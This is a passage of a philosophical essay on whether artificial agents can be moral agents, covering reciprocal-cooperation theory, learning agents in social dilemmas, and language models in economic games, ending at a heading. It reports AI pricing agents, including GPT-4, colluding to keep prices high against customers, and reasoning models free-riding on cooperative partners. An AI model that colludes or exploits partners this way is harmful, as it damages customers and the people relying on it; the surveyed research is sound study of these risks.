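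Other economists think people care about fairness for its own sake, and Danielson's encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Morality*, mentions experiments in which most subjects carried out irrational threats to punish unfairness. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers. But if he is roughly right about the rest, a rule that prudent restraint never counts as moral would exclude much of what people call decent behaviour. It seems better to say that an agent that cooperates only for later gain is less trustworthy than one that would cooperate without it, and perhaps less admirable.

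### Whose interest the agent restrains

A learning agent adjusts its behaviour to increase a number called its reward, and its designer decides what the number measures. If the reward already includes other agents' welfare, cooperating may simply be the best way to increase it, so it is unclear what the agent is restraining.

Suppose a designer rewards an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma with its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's. If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 2 + 2*w* for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, it gets 3*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting. In both cases cooperating is better whenever *w* is more than a half. The agent then faces no dilemma, although someone who saw only the original payoffs would think it did.

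The table compares three agents in single games. The joint payoff is the sum of both players' payoffs, so *w* is 1. The overriding rule is to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate.

| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | What it gives up against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own payoff | Defects | Defects | Nothing |
| Trained on the joint payoff | Cooperates | Cooperates | One unit of payoff, but no reward |
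| Trained on its own payoff, with an overriding rule | Cooperates | Defects | One unit of both payoff and reward |

The agent trained on the joint payoff cooperates unconditionally. Even against a defector, it gets a reward of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating and the defector exploits it. The agent with the overriding rule comes closest to what Mackie called morality in the narrow sense, in which the agent feels a check on his inclinations. This agent presumably feels nothing, but its learned estimates rank defecting above cooperating, and the rule stops it from acting on them.

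MacIntosh presents Gauthier with a dilemma that fits these last two agents. A constrained disposition might be a mechanism, such as a reflex or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it prefers at the time, so its cooperation isn't voluntary. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with those who share the preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from exploiting them. Then the agent cooperates voluntarily, but nothing constrains it, because it is doing what it most wants. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should accept that the disposition is a preference and give up the claim that it is a constraint.

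The dilemma seems to demand too much, though. Someone who repays a loan because she wants to keep her word is doing what she most wants overall, but she is still restraining herself, because she also wants the money. Restraint in this sense requires a conflict between an agent's aims, and the aim that prevails can be the agent's own. The agent trained on the joint payoff might have a weak form of this conflict, since cooperating with a cooperator lowers one of the two payoffs in its reward and raises the other.

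It is harder to say what makes either number the agent's own. The borrower needs food and shelter whatever anyone has taught her to value. A program trained from scratch has no such needs, and a payoff belongs to it mainly in the sense that an experimenter assigns it to the program. When a shop's pricing program refrains from undercutting a competitor, the shop's owner gains or loses the money, so any interest the program restrains may be the owner's.

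A functionalist can reply that morality's function is to restrain action, and that it doesn't matter whether the agent has to overcome a desire. Natural selection led parents to look after their children partly by making them enjoy it, and we don't think less of parents for that enjoyment. On this view, an agent restrains itself if it takes less than it would have taken had other agents' payoffs made no difference to it. Experiments can test this by training the same agent with and without others' payoffs added to its reward. By this definition, the agent trained on the joint payoff does restrain itself, although it loses no reward by doing so and has no temptation to resist. The definition is adequate for a functional account of morality, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks moral agents must sometimes find morality hard.

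### Those with nothing to offer

Infants, animals and people who don't exist yet cannot return a favour. If morality consists only in restraint for mutual gain, there seems to be no reason not to harm them. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

The functional account can indirectly protect some of those who cannot reciprocate. Most infants have adults who love them, and anyone who wants those adults to cooperate has a reason not to harm the infants. Pets are safer than rats largely because people love them too. Infants also grow up, so treating them well now may bring benefits later. Neither consideration protects a dying orphan whom nobody knows. People born in 200 years can benefit from what people do today, but they cannot reward or punish anyone alive now.

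Curry's theory does somewhat better because it includes duties to kin, but those duties would mainly protect one's own infants. Kitcher's theory is more promising. He describes morality's original function as remedying failures to respond to others' needs, and an animal or a stranger's baby has needs. But remedying such failures needn't benefit the person who responds, so this function differs from restraint for shared benefit.

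The question of who is a moral agent is hard to separate from the question of who is a moral patient, though a functionalist might reply that his account addresses only the first and leaves the second to others. A robot that kept every bargain with people but tortured stray dogs whenever this was profitable would perform the function perfectly. Most people would say that it acted wrongly, but the functionalist's account gives no reason to say so.

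The unconditional cooperator has plenty to offer, but because it offers this to everyone, nobody needs to give it anything in return. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator therefore exploits it, which is why Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster. Danielson took the charge seriously enough to title a chapter of his book *Artificial Morality* "A Moral Monster?". He again replied that reciprocal cooperators protect a society from straightforward maximisers by driving out the unconditional cooperators that the maximisers prey on.

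Philipps responds by replacing the programs with people. Danielson's reasoning would then imply that we should get rid of careless people to deprive swindlers of their income, or of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He compares it to Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which likens moneylenders to pike among carp because they shake people out of their sluggishness. Bentham's argument was influential in Germany, where the criminal code of 1871 originally did not mention usury. Philipps says that such arguments are built like a theodicy, which justifies God by presenting evil as a means to good. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality fails as soon as one pictures real people in real situations. But he doesn't dismiss Danielson's work as an empty game, because people often use this pattern of argument in politics and law.

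Danielson has a partial defence. A strategy can die out in a simulation without this representing anyone's death. If programs represent people's habits, unconditional cooperators become rarer because people learn not to be so easy to cheat, and they may be glad they learned. The comparison with attacks on asylum seekers is therefore unfair, because asylum seekers can't respond by ceasing to be asylum seekers. But the defence doesn't justify teaching people by cheating them, which gives the person cheated a payoff of 0 and the cheater 3.

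A society can also be protected without exploitation. A guardian program could cooperate with unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and other guardians, and defect against any program that would exploit an unconditional cooperator. In a population of only guardians and unconditional cooperators, where *x* is the share of unconditional cooperators, every resident gets 2. A lone reciprocal cooperator or straightforward maximiser gets 3 from the unconditional cooperators and 1 from the guardians, an average of 1 + 2*x*, so it does better than the residents only if *x* is more than half. Conditional cooperators, by contrast, cannot keep reciprocal cooperators out as long as there is anyone to exploit.

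Guardians are an imperfect solution because they do no better than the unconditional cooperators they protect, who could therefore become a majority by chance. A guardian must also find out how each player would treat third parties, which takes more work than finding out how that player would treat the guardian. Still, guardians are enough to show that Danielson's evolutionary argument doesn't require exploitation. Exploitation also erodes the trust that cooperation depends on, and Kuipers fears this would leave a society less able to cope with threats such as climate change.

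### Thieves, cartels and pricing algorithms

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates points out that even a gang of thieves would achieve nothing if its members wronged one another. The prisoner's dilemma began as a story about such a gang. If the two suspects did commit a robbery, their victim would much prefer them to defect by confessing.

Companies that agree to keep prices high are in the same position. Each could win customers by undercutting the others, but they all earn more, at their customers' expense, if nobody does.

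Pricing programs can reach this result without any agreement. Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), simulated markets in which each seller used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. In the main experiment, two programs each chose from 15 prices. They stored only the prices both had charged in the previous round and could not communicate. The economists ran each experiment 1,000 times.

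The economists measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, the profit of a single monopoly. The two programs typically reached between 70 and 90 per cent. With the main settings, the average was 85 per cent for two sellers, 64 per cent for three and 56 per cent for four. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then restore the high price without being told to do either.

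The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin argued that high prices in such simulations may instead come from too little exploration. A program that hasn't tried enough low prices may not have found out that undercutting is profitable, in which case its high prices don't show restraint. The retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed is better evidence of restraint, because it shows that the programs' prices depended on each other's conduct.

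Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each copy received the recent prices, sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither told it to collude. One also warned it not to undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that lower prices usually mean more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, and were higher with the warning. The models' notes suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

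In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that language models selling several products could divide the market, with each dominating different products. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, though some models did so more readily than others. The models in these studies are now old, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is among current systems.

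Anyone who excludes tit-for-tat from morality because it is merely prudent can exclude these programs too, since they refrain from undercutting for the sake of later profit. But this doesn't exclude every cartel. Two conditional cooperators that could read each other's code would keep prices high even if they met only once, with no later profit to protect. Each would give up the extra profit from undercutting, and the customers would be no better off.

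A functionalist could accept that the cartel has a morality of its own. People do admire loyalty among criminals to some extent, and loyalty to one's group is on Curry's list of moral values. A thief who goes to prison rather than betray his partner seems to have a virtue that he is using badly. But if morality is only about sustaining shared benefit within a group, a functionalist can't say that he is using it badly, and would also have to count a cartel as morally better the more reliably its members stuck together against their customers.

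### Whether impartiality repairs the account

The obvious remedy is to require that the benefit be shared by everyone the arrangement affects. Suppose two sellers each gain 1 by keeping prices high, and their customers lose 3 in total. The sellers benefit, but the group as a whole loses 1, so their restraint no longer counts as moral.

Functionalists can defend this much within their own account. Customers can cooperate too. They pay their bills, obey laws that protect shops and sometimes lend companies money, and they can withdraw their cooperation if companies cheat them. An arrangement that includes both buyers and sellers solves a larger cooperation problem than one that includes only sellers. If morality's function is to produce shared benefit, the larger arrangement serves that function better.

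It is less clear how to define impartiality. Philipps considers using Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, as a default rule for players who would otherwise be stuck. If the imperative requires only consistency, it doesn't help, because two prisoners who both defect are just as consistent as two who cooperate, even though they spend longer in prison. Hegel made the same objection to Kant's claim that if everyone stole money left in their care, the practice of leaving deposits would cease to exist. He replied that a world without deposits involves no contradiction.

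Binmore has a more definite proposal, which Rasmusen (1995) describes in a review of Binmore's book *Playing Fair*. Binmore imagines a "game of morals", which is the game of life with one extra move. At any point, a player can call for everyone to go behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which position in society they will occupy, and then have the positions reshuffled. Somebody else may call for another reshuffle later. A set of conventions is fair if nobody would call for a reshuffle. The price-fixing arrangement would probably fail this test, because sellers and customers could end up in each other's positions and would all have to consider the harm high prices do to customers.

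This is a stronger form of impartiality than consistency, and it stays close to the functional account, because Binmore uses fairness to choose among arrangements that self-interested players can already sustain. But for the same reason, fairness can't require more of them than self-interest will support. It also matters who is allowed to call for a reshuffle, because dogs and people who don't exist yet can't. Someone could stipulate that the positions behind the veil include theirs, but the players would gain nothing from this, so the justification would have to be that dogs and future people matter in themselves.

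Impartiality therefore extends the account to outsiders who could become partners. To protect beings who never could, a functionalist has to add a judgement about whose interests count, and that judgement doesn't follow from the benefits of cooperation. Philipps accepts something like this. He recommends testing rules against one another in simulations to see which are robust, but choosing among them by moral concepts that don't come from the simulations. This is a sensible way to design artificial agents, though it means that morality involves more than performing the function.

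The repaired account also requires more of a machine. FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove that its partner will, needs only its partner's code. An impartial agent would have to recognise who else its cooperation affects and be able to refuse a deal that harmed them. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied could not do this because they observed only the last pair of prices. If a designer subtracted customers' losses from the programs' reward, prices would probably fall, but the programs would still have no representation of the customers.

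## What learning agents do in mixed-motive games

Danielson's programs cooperate because he wrote the rules they follow. Learning agents start without such rules and get their behaviour from rewards or training text, so experimenters can investigate how much of it is restraint for shared benefit. A functionalist who wanted to credit a learning agent with morality would need its restraint to pass four tests:

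- Cost: the agent takes less than it would have taken if other agents' payoffs had made no difference to it.
- Conditionality: it holds back for agents that hold back in return, and stops doing so for agents that exploit it.
- Robustness: it behaves the same way when somebody rewords the situation or brings in a new partner.
- Transfer: it also restrains itself in unfamiliar games, by choosing whichever move serves the shared benefit there.

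An agent with nothing to gain from defecting doesn't meet the requirement that cooperating means giving something up, and an agent that always cooperates doesn't meet the requirement that cooperation depends on what the other player does. If renaming the two moves changes what an agent does, it has probably learned something about the names. To transfer cooperation to a new game, an agent must do more than repeat a move, because a move that helps both players in one game can hurt both in another.

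Conditionality is the most disputable of the four tests, because it excludes restraint towards infants and others who can offer nothing in return. But it suits an account in which morality works through mutual restraint.

### Learners that pursue only their own reward

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperating in real dilemmas is a way of behaving over time, which an agent must learn to carry out, rather than a single move as in a payoff table. They built two simple video games, each with two agents that learned by trial and error. Each agent used a small neural network to estimate the long-run reward of its possible actions, and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings.

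In the first game, Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a while. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, but it lets the agent collect apples alone while the rival is gone. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a removed rival stayed out longer.

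Leibo and colleagues classed the peaceful agents as cooperators, but these agents gave up nothing by leaving their rivals alone. When apples grow back faster than an agent can collect them, it gains nothing by removing its rival. Agents with larger networks fired more, which the researchers explained by the difficulty of aiming at a moving target. Some agents may therefore have been peaceful because they hadn't learned to aim.

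In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired at rivals more often. Removing a rival brings more reward later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. With tit-for-tat, by contrast, a longer future makes cooperation more rewarding.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger. Some found each other first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Here larger networks made the agents more cooperative, because coordinating a hunt is harder to learn than hunting alone.

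The researchers also matched trained agents against one another to estimate the payoffs of cooperating and defecting, and found prisoner's dilemmas in both games. Someone with only the payoff tables would have expected network size to have the same effect in both. The agents' behaviour depended partly on whether cooperation or defection was easier to learn, so it is weak evidence of any disposition towards others.

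### Adding guilt and envy to the reward

A year later, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a dislike of unequal results. They took the idea from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money to avoid or correct unfairness. If there are N players and r_i is player i's payoff, that player's utility is

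U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players j. The term with α lowers the player's utility when others are ahead, and the term with β lowers it when the player is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these to simple models of envy and guilt.

In a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator finishes three units ahead, so the formula gives it a utility of 3 − 3β, compared with 2 for cooperating. It does better to cooperate if β is more than a third. Against a defector, it gets −3α for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. An agent with enough guilt is therefore a conditional cooperator, unlike an agent trained on the joint payoff, which cooperates even with defectors.

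Hughes and colleagues used two larger games, each with five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody removes waste from a water supply elsewhere, so each agent does better by staying in the field while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point of reward to fine another agent 50.

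To confirm that agents earned less by cooperating than by defecting, the researchers forced some agents to do one or the other and compared what one more agent would earn from each choice. They then adapted the formula to compare running totals of recent rewards, which every agent could observe. This was a kind of transparency, though it covered the agents' results and not their dispositions.

Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt learned to have two members clean regularly, and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent preserved the apples by fining agents that took too many.

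The two mechanisms are morally quite different. The agents that cleaned were responding to a term in their own reward. Most of the agents in Harvest could be entirely selfish, since they held back because of the fines, much as Mackie's chained soldier stays at his post because of the chain. The fines also wasted a large part of what the group produced.

Three further games directly test whether agents will act in ways that lower their own payoff. In one, an agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends those it hasn't yet eaten to another agent. Selfish learners never pressed it, but agents with guilt did, although this could only lower their own payoff. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, though they gained nothing by it. The envy term that preserved the apples in Harvest can thus also make an agent destroy other agents'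 apples when no one benefits.

These agents did less well on the other tests. The formula predicts conditional cooperation in a single dilemma, but Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group had it. Trained agents also did not carry their behaviour from one game to another. The researchers used the same formula in both games, but guilt was mainly useful in one and envy in the other.

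When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared. They concluded that the signal works as an early warning, penalising an agent when it defects, well before the damage to the group appears. This fits the functional account rather well, since guilt in people may do something similar.

Other researchers have set out to build agents that cooperate conditionally. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes agents that start by cooperating, respond to defection and are willing to cooperate again. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *SocialJax* that Melting Pot, an earlier collection of games, measures how well trained agents do with partners they haven't met. This is a better test than self-play, where an agent may only have learned to fit in with its own training group.

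### Rewards based on moral theories

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned several moral theories into rewards for learning agents. The agents used Q-learning, as the pricing programs did, and each played 10,000 rounds against another learner, with only the previous round's moves as input. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1.

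The utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs. The equality reward divides the difference between the payoffs by their sum and subtracts the result from 1. The kindness reward is 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A mixed reward averages the equality reward with a scaled-down kindness reward, in which cooperating earns 1 instead of 5. These formulas give the following rewards for one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

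| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian, kindness and mixed rewards all make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. An agent that learns to maximize any of them perfectly will always cooperate, so the reward's design makes it fail the test of conditionality. Under the equality reward, the better choice depends on what the other player does, but mutual defection and mutual cooperation both earn the maximum reward. Two agents with this reward could therefore settle on defecting, even though they would score a third fewer points than if they both cooperated.

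The remaining reward defines what Tennant and colleagues call a deontological agent, which follows a norm instead of aiming at a result. It loses 5 if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. Of the five agents, this is the closest to Gauthier's constrained maximiser, though it responds to the other player's last move rather than to a prediction of the next one. The reward also gives the agent no positive reason to cooperate with a player who has just defected. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) extends this approach to mixed populations and finds that some moral agents can steer selfish ones towards cooperating.

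### Training a language model on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) then tried similar rewards on a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mostly against tit-for-tat. They showed the model the payoffs and the previous round's moves and asked it to get the highest possible score. They didn't name the game, and they called cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2", so that the model would be less likely to repeat text about the prisoner's dilemma from its pretraining data.

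The researchers ran each kind of training five times, with 1,000 episodes per run. They compared a reward for the model's own points, the utilitarian reward, the deontological reward with a penalty of 3, and the model's own points combined with that penalty.

The model learned to defect when it was rewarded for its own points. This was selfish but also a poor strategy, because always cooperating against tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns only 1 after the first round. With the utilitarian reward, the model learned to cooperate. With the deontological reward, it almost completely stopped defecting against players who had just cooperated. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, which the reward didn't require.

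Under the combined reward, if the other player cooperated last time, the penalty reduces the payoffs for defecting from 4 and 1 to 1 and −2, so the model does better by cooperating, which gives 3 or 0. If the other player defected last time, there is no penalty, and defecting gives one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does now. Counting one move at a time, the reward therefore favours tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players keep repeating whatever pattern they started with, and each training episode started from a random pair of past moves. This may be why the trained model cooperated and defected about equally often, while still avoiding defecting against a cooperator.

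In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish strategy, and in later tests it played much like models given only moral training. The disposition was therefore easy to change in that direction, though it might not be as easy to change back.

The transfer tests used four other games and new names for the moves, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. The opponent moved at random, so it was also a new partner. In every game, the deontological model hardly ever defected against a player who had just cooperated. It mostly defected after a defection. By the standard of its own norm, it passed the tests of conditionality and transfer and adapted to a new partner.

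One of the new games, Iterated Defective Coordination, shows why that standard isn't enough. It pays each player 1 if both choose the move called cooperating, 4 if both choose the move called defecting, and nothing if their choices differ. Against an opponent that picks each move half the time, "cooperating" earns each player an average of 0.5 and "defecting" earns each 2. Following the norm therefore makes both players worse off whenever the opponent's last move was "cooperate". The utilitarian model did even worse by its own standard. It had learned a move that produced the largest total in the prisoner's dilemma but hadn't learned to look for the largest total, so it cooperated in every game, whatever the payoffs.

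The model's behaviour also changed when the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action1" now meant defecting. They concluded that it had attached meanings to the names during training and could not reason with those meanings reversed. Cooperation had the lower number in both the original and the new pair of names, so some of the apparent transfer might be a preference for lower numbers. The models even tended to make similar choices when given unrelated requests that mentioned a game but gave no payoffs.

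*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the work on similar grounds, arguing that the training and test games are too alike to establish generalisation. It adds that a reward for the final choice ignores the reasoning behind it. The deontological training probably produced a robust conditional rule about moves with certain names. A functional account needs a rule about benefits, under which the agent changes its move when the payoffs change.

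A different method is to show the model correct answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o to reproduce the computed best strategies for a selfish and a moral agent in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. This makes the intended preferences explicit, but the economists' formula already determines how to weigh the agent's interests against others'. Testing whether the model can weigh them itself would require games for which it has seen no answers.

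### Language models without special training

Most studies of language models use them as released. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4, play repeated two-player games. Tennant and colleagues describe the models' play in the prisoner's dilemma as sensible but "unforgiving", meaning that a model kept defecting after the other player had defected. This behaviour is conditional but harsh, since one mistake can end cooperation for good.

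By contrast, *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests ways of sustaining cooperation in four social dilemmas, cites a 2025 study in which earlier language models were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate. The two sets of findings may not conflict, because the models and instructions may have differed, but they make it unsafe to generalize about how language models play.

Even consistent retaliation might be merely prudent. Experimenters could rule this out by having a model play only once, after reading its partner's program, and varying only whether the partner cooperates unconditionally or only if the model does. A constrained maximiser would cooperate with both versions of the partner, while Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would exploit the unconditional one.

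In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Backmann and colleagues looked more directly at what agents do when acting morally lowers their payoff. Their simulation, MoralSim, places a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game in a story where the profitable choice conflicts with a moral norm. They varied the story, the other players' behaviour, and whether an agent whose payoff was too low risked being unable to continue. The models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, often failed to act on the moral norm even when the story made it explicit, particularly when doing so would lower their payoff. The models also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game.

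Sensitivity to how a situation is described can count for or against an agent on the test of robustness. People are sensitive to this too, as the Orma were when they recognised a laboratory game as *harambee*. An agent that noticed a real moral difference between two stories would be right to treat them differently. But if the stories differ only in wording, or if the agent recognises the norm and follows it only when this takes little sacrifice, then little in its behaviour counts as moral agency on the functional account.

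*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a lake of fish. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes and the stock doubles every month, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each month indefinitely, because the 50 tonnes they leave will grow back to 100. If they take 15 each, the remaining 25 tonnes will grow to only 50, which is too little for another catch of 75. Most of the models exhausted the resource, and even the best preserved it in only about half of their runs.

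A model may exhaust the lake because it hasn't worked out how much the group can safely take, rather than out of greed, just as some of the agents in Gathering may not have learned to aim. A model that preserves the lake may be doing so for itself rather than for others, since every fisher benefits from next month's fish. The more recent *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines self-sacrifice in a GovSim commons. Sacrifice would be better evidence that an agent restrains itself even when it loses by doing so, though it loses only its place in the simulation.

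### When deliberation lowers cooperation

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Two studies from 2025 found that they cooperated less well than other language models in public goods games, despite being better at seeing consequences.

In a typical game of this kind, four players have 100 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 200 points. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 250, and the others get 150. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the player who contributed it, so a player always earns more in a single round by keeping it. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 100.

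In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, into groups that played the game repeatedly. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons at length before answering. They ran each mixture of the two models 100 times. Cooperation fell steadily as the proportion of o1 rose. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

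GPT-4o also contributed less when it played with o1. This suggests that its generosity was at least partly conditional, as the functional account requires. o1 took advantage of partners that contributed, so it behaved more like a straightforward maximiser than a constrained one.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita and colleagues added sanctions by letting models join an institution whose members could punish one another. The non-reasoning models joined more often, contributed more and earned more, with almost no free-riding, while the reasoning models defected much more often. The researchers also classified the models' explanations for their choices. One category covered maximising payoffs, free-riding and the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

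Neither study proves that deliberation itself makes a model selfish, because reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training as well as in how long they work on an answer. Developers may have rewarded a reasoning model for solving mathematical problems, and it may have learned to treat any table of payoffs as another problem with a correct answer. If so, its reasoning might lead it to cooperate if it treated the game as a moral problem instead.

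The pattern also varied between developers. Li and Shirado found that Google's reasoning model, like OpenAI's, cooperated and punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished less than their counterparts when they were the victims of unfairness, but more when they were bystanders and in the ultimatum game, where a player who rejects an unfair offer gets nothing. A bystander who punishes in these games gives something up to support a norm, so this is some evidence that the models act on a concern for fairness even at their own expense. All these models have since been replaced several times, and their successors may behave differently.

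The results still make it hard to take a model's generosity at face value. If an agent contributes only because it hasn't noticed that keeping its points would leave it better off, it isn't resisting a temptation. Gauthier wanted restraint to survive reflection. A functionalist might reply that morality often works through habit, and that people who calculate whether to be decent are not obviously better at being decent. That is fair, but a habit that disappears as soon as an agent can calculate does not very reliably secure shared benefit.

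### From playing a game to having a capacity

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, including the argument for defecting and praise for tit-for-tat, so either kind of play could be repetition of that text. Hiding the game's name, as Tennant and colleagues did, makes this less likely, but a model may still recognise the payoff table. They also wrote a version without numbers, in which two friends share a flat and each would prefer the other to clean it. A better test would use games that nobody has written about and vary which move produces the shared benefit, so that a model repeating its training text would be right only by luck.

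Instructions can also make a model's behavior hard to interpret. A model that defects after being told to get the highest possible score may just be doing as it was told, and one that cooperates after being told to play a generous villager may just be playing the role. Tennant and colleagues note that some researchers interpret models' apparent values as "moral mimicry" of the people they are talking to. An experimenter can check for this by giving the same model several roles and looking for what stays constant. If a model played a ruthless trader convincingly but refused to cheat a partner who had trusted it, the experimenter could credit the refusal to the model rather than the role.

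Roles matter outside the laboratory too. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect more assistants to act on behalf of users, and warn that competent agents doing this can produce poor results for everyone. An assistant's play for its user might reveal little about its other dispositions, just as a lawyer who bargains hard for a client may be kind at home. But an assistant has no home life, so its conduct in its various roles may be the only evidence of those dispositions.

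It is also doubtful that the payoffs are real gains and losses for artificial agents. Economists usually pay participants based on their results, so a generous choice costs the participant money. A language model's points are numbers in a text, and losing them doesn't affect what it can do afterwards. In training, rewards do change the network, but it is unclear whether a low reward is a loss to the agent.

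Experimenters could make the sacrifice more real by letting the agent exchange points for something it needs for an assignment, such as computing time or extra attempts at a problem. They could then measure how much worse it does at the assignment after helping a partner, and compare it with an otherwise identical agent whose training ignored other agents' payoffs. If it kept giving up time for partners that had earned its cooperation, and stopped when they exploited it, its restraint would at least make it less successful at something it was trying to do.

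## The objection that a moral agent must be conscious

An agent could pass every test of restraint described so far and still lack phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). On the standard view, it would then not be a moral agent, however well it treated its partners.

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma concludes that a moral agent must be conscious, based on assumptions about moral agency that he takes to be uncontroversial.

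1. A moral agent is something accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
2. Only an agent can be accountable, and an agent is an intentional being that performs acts. Dogs perform acts. Trees do not, because growing leaves isn't an act.
3. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, which requires at least that it be their direct cause. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, he hasn't freely chosen what he does next.
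4. A moral agent must know right from wrong.
5. Each of these conditions presupposes consciousness.
6. Therefore a machine can be a moral agent only if it is conscious.

According to Himma, knowing right from wrong consists of four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm someone who has done nothing to warrant it. It must pick out the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head. And it must apply the principle correctly in clear cases, for example by recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to somebody.

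Step 5 is the controversial one because, as Himma acknowledges, none of the conditions mentions consciousness. On accountability, he argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. That may be right about punishment, but an act might be wrong even if there were no point in punishing the agent. He also holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. But the four abilities mostly consist of sorting cases and drawing conclusions, and language models can already do some of this, at least outwardly. Anyone who denies that their performance is real understanding has to explain what experience would add to it.

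### Moral zombies

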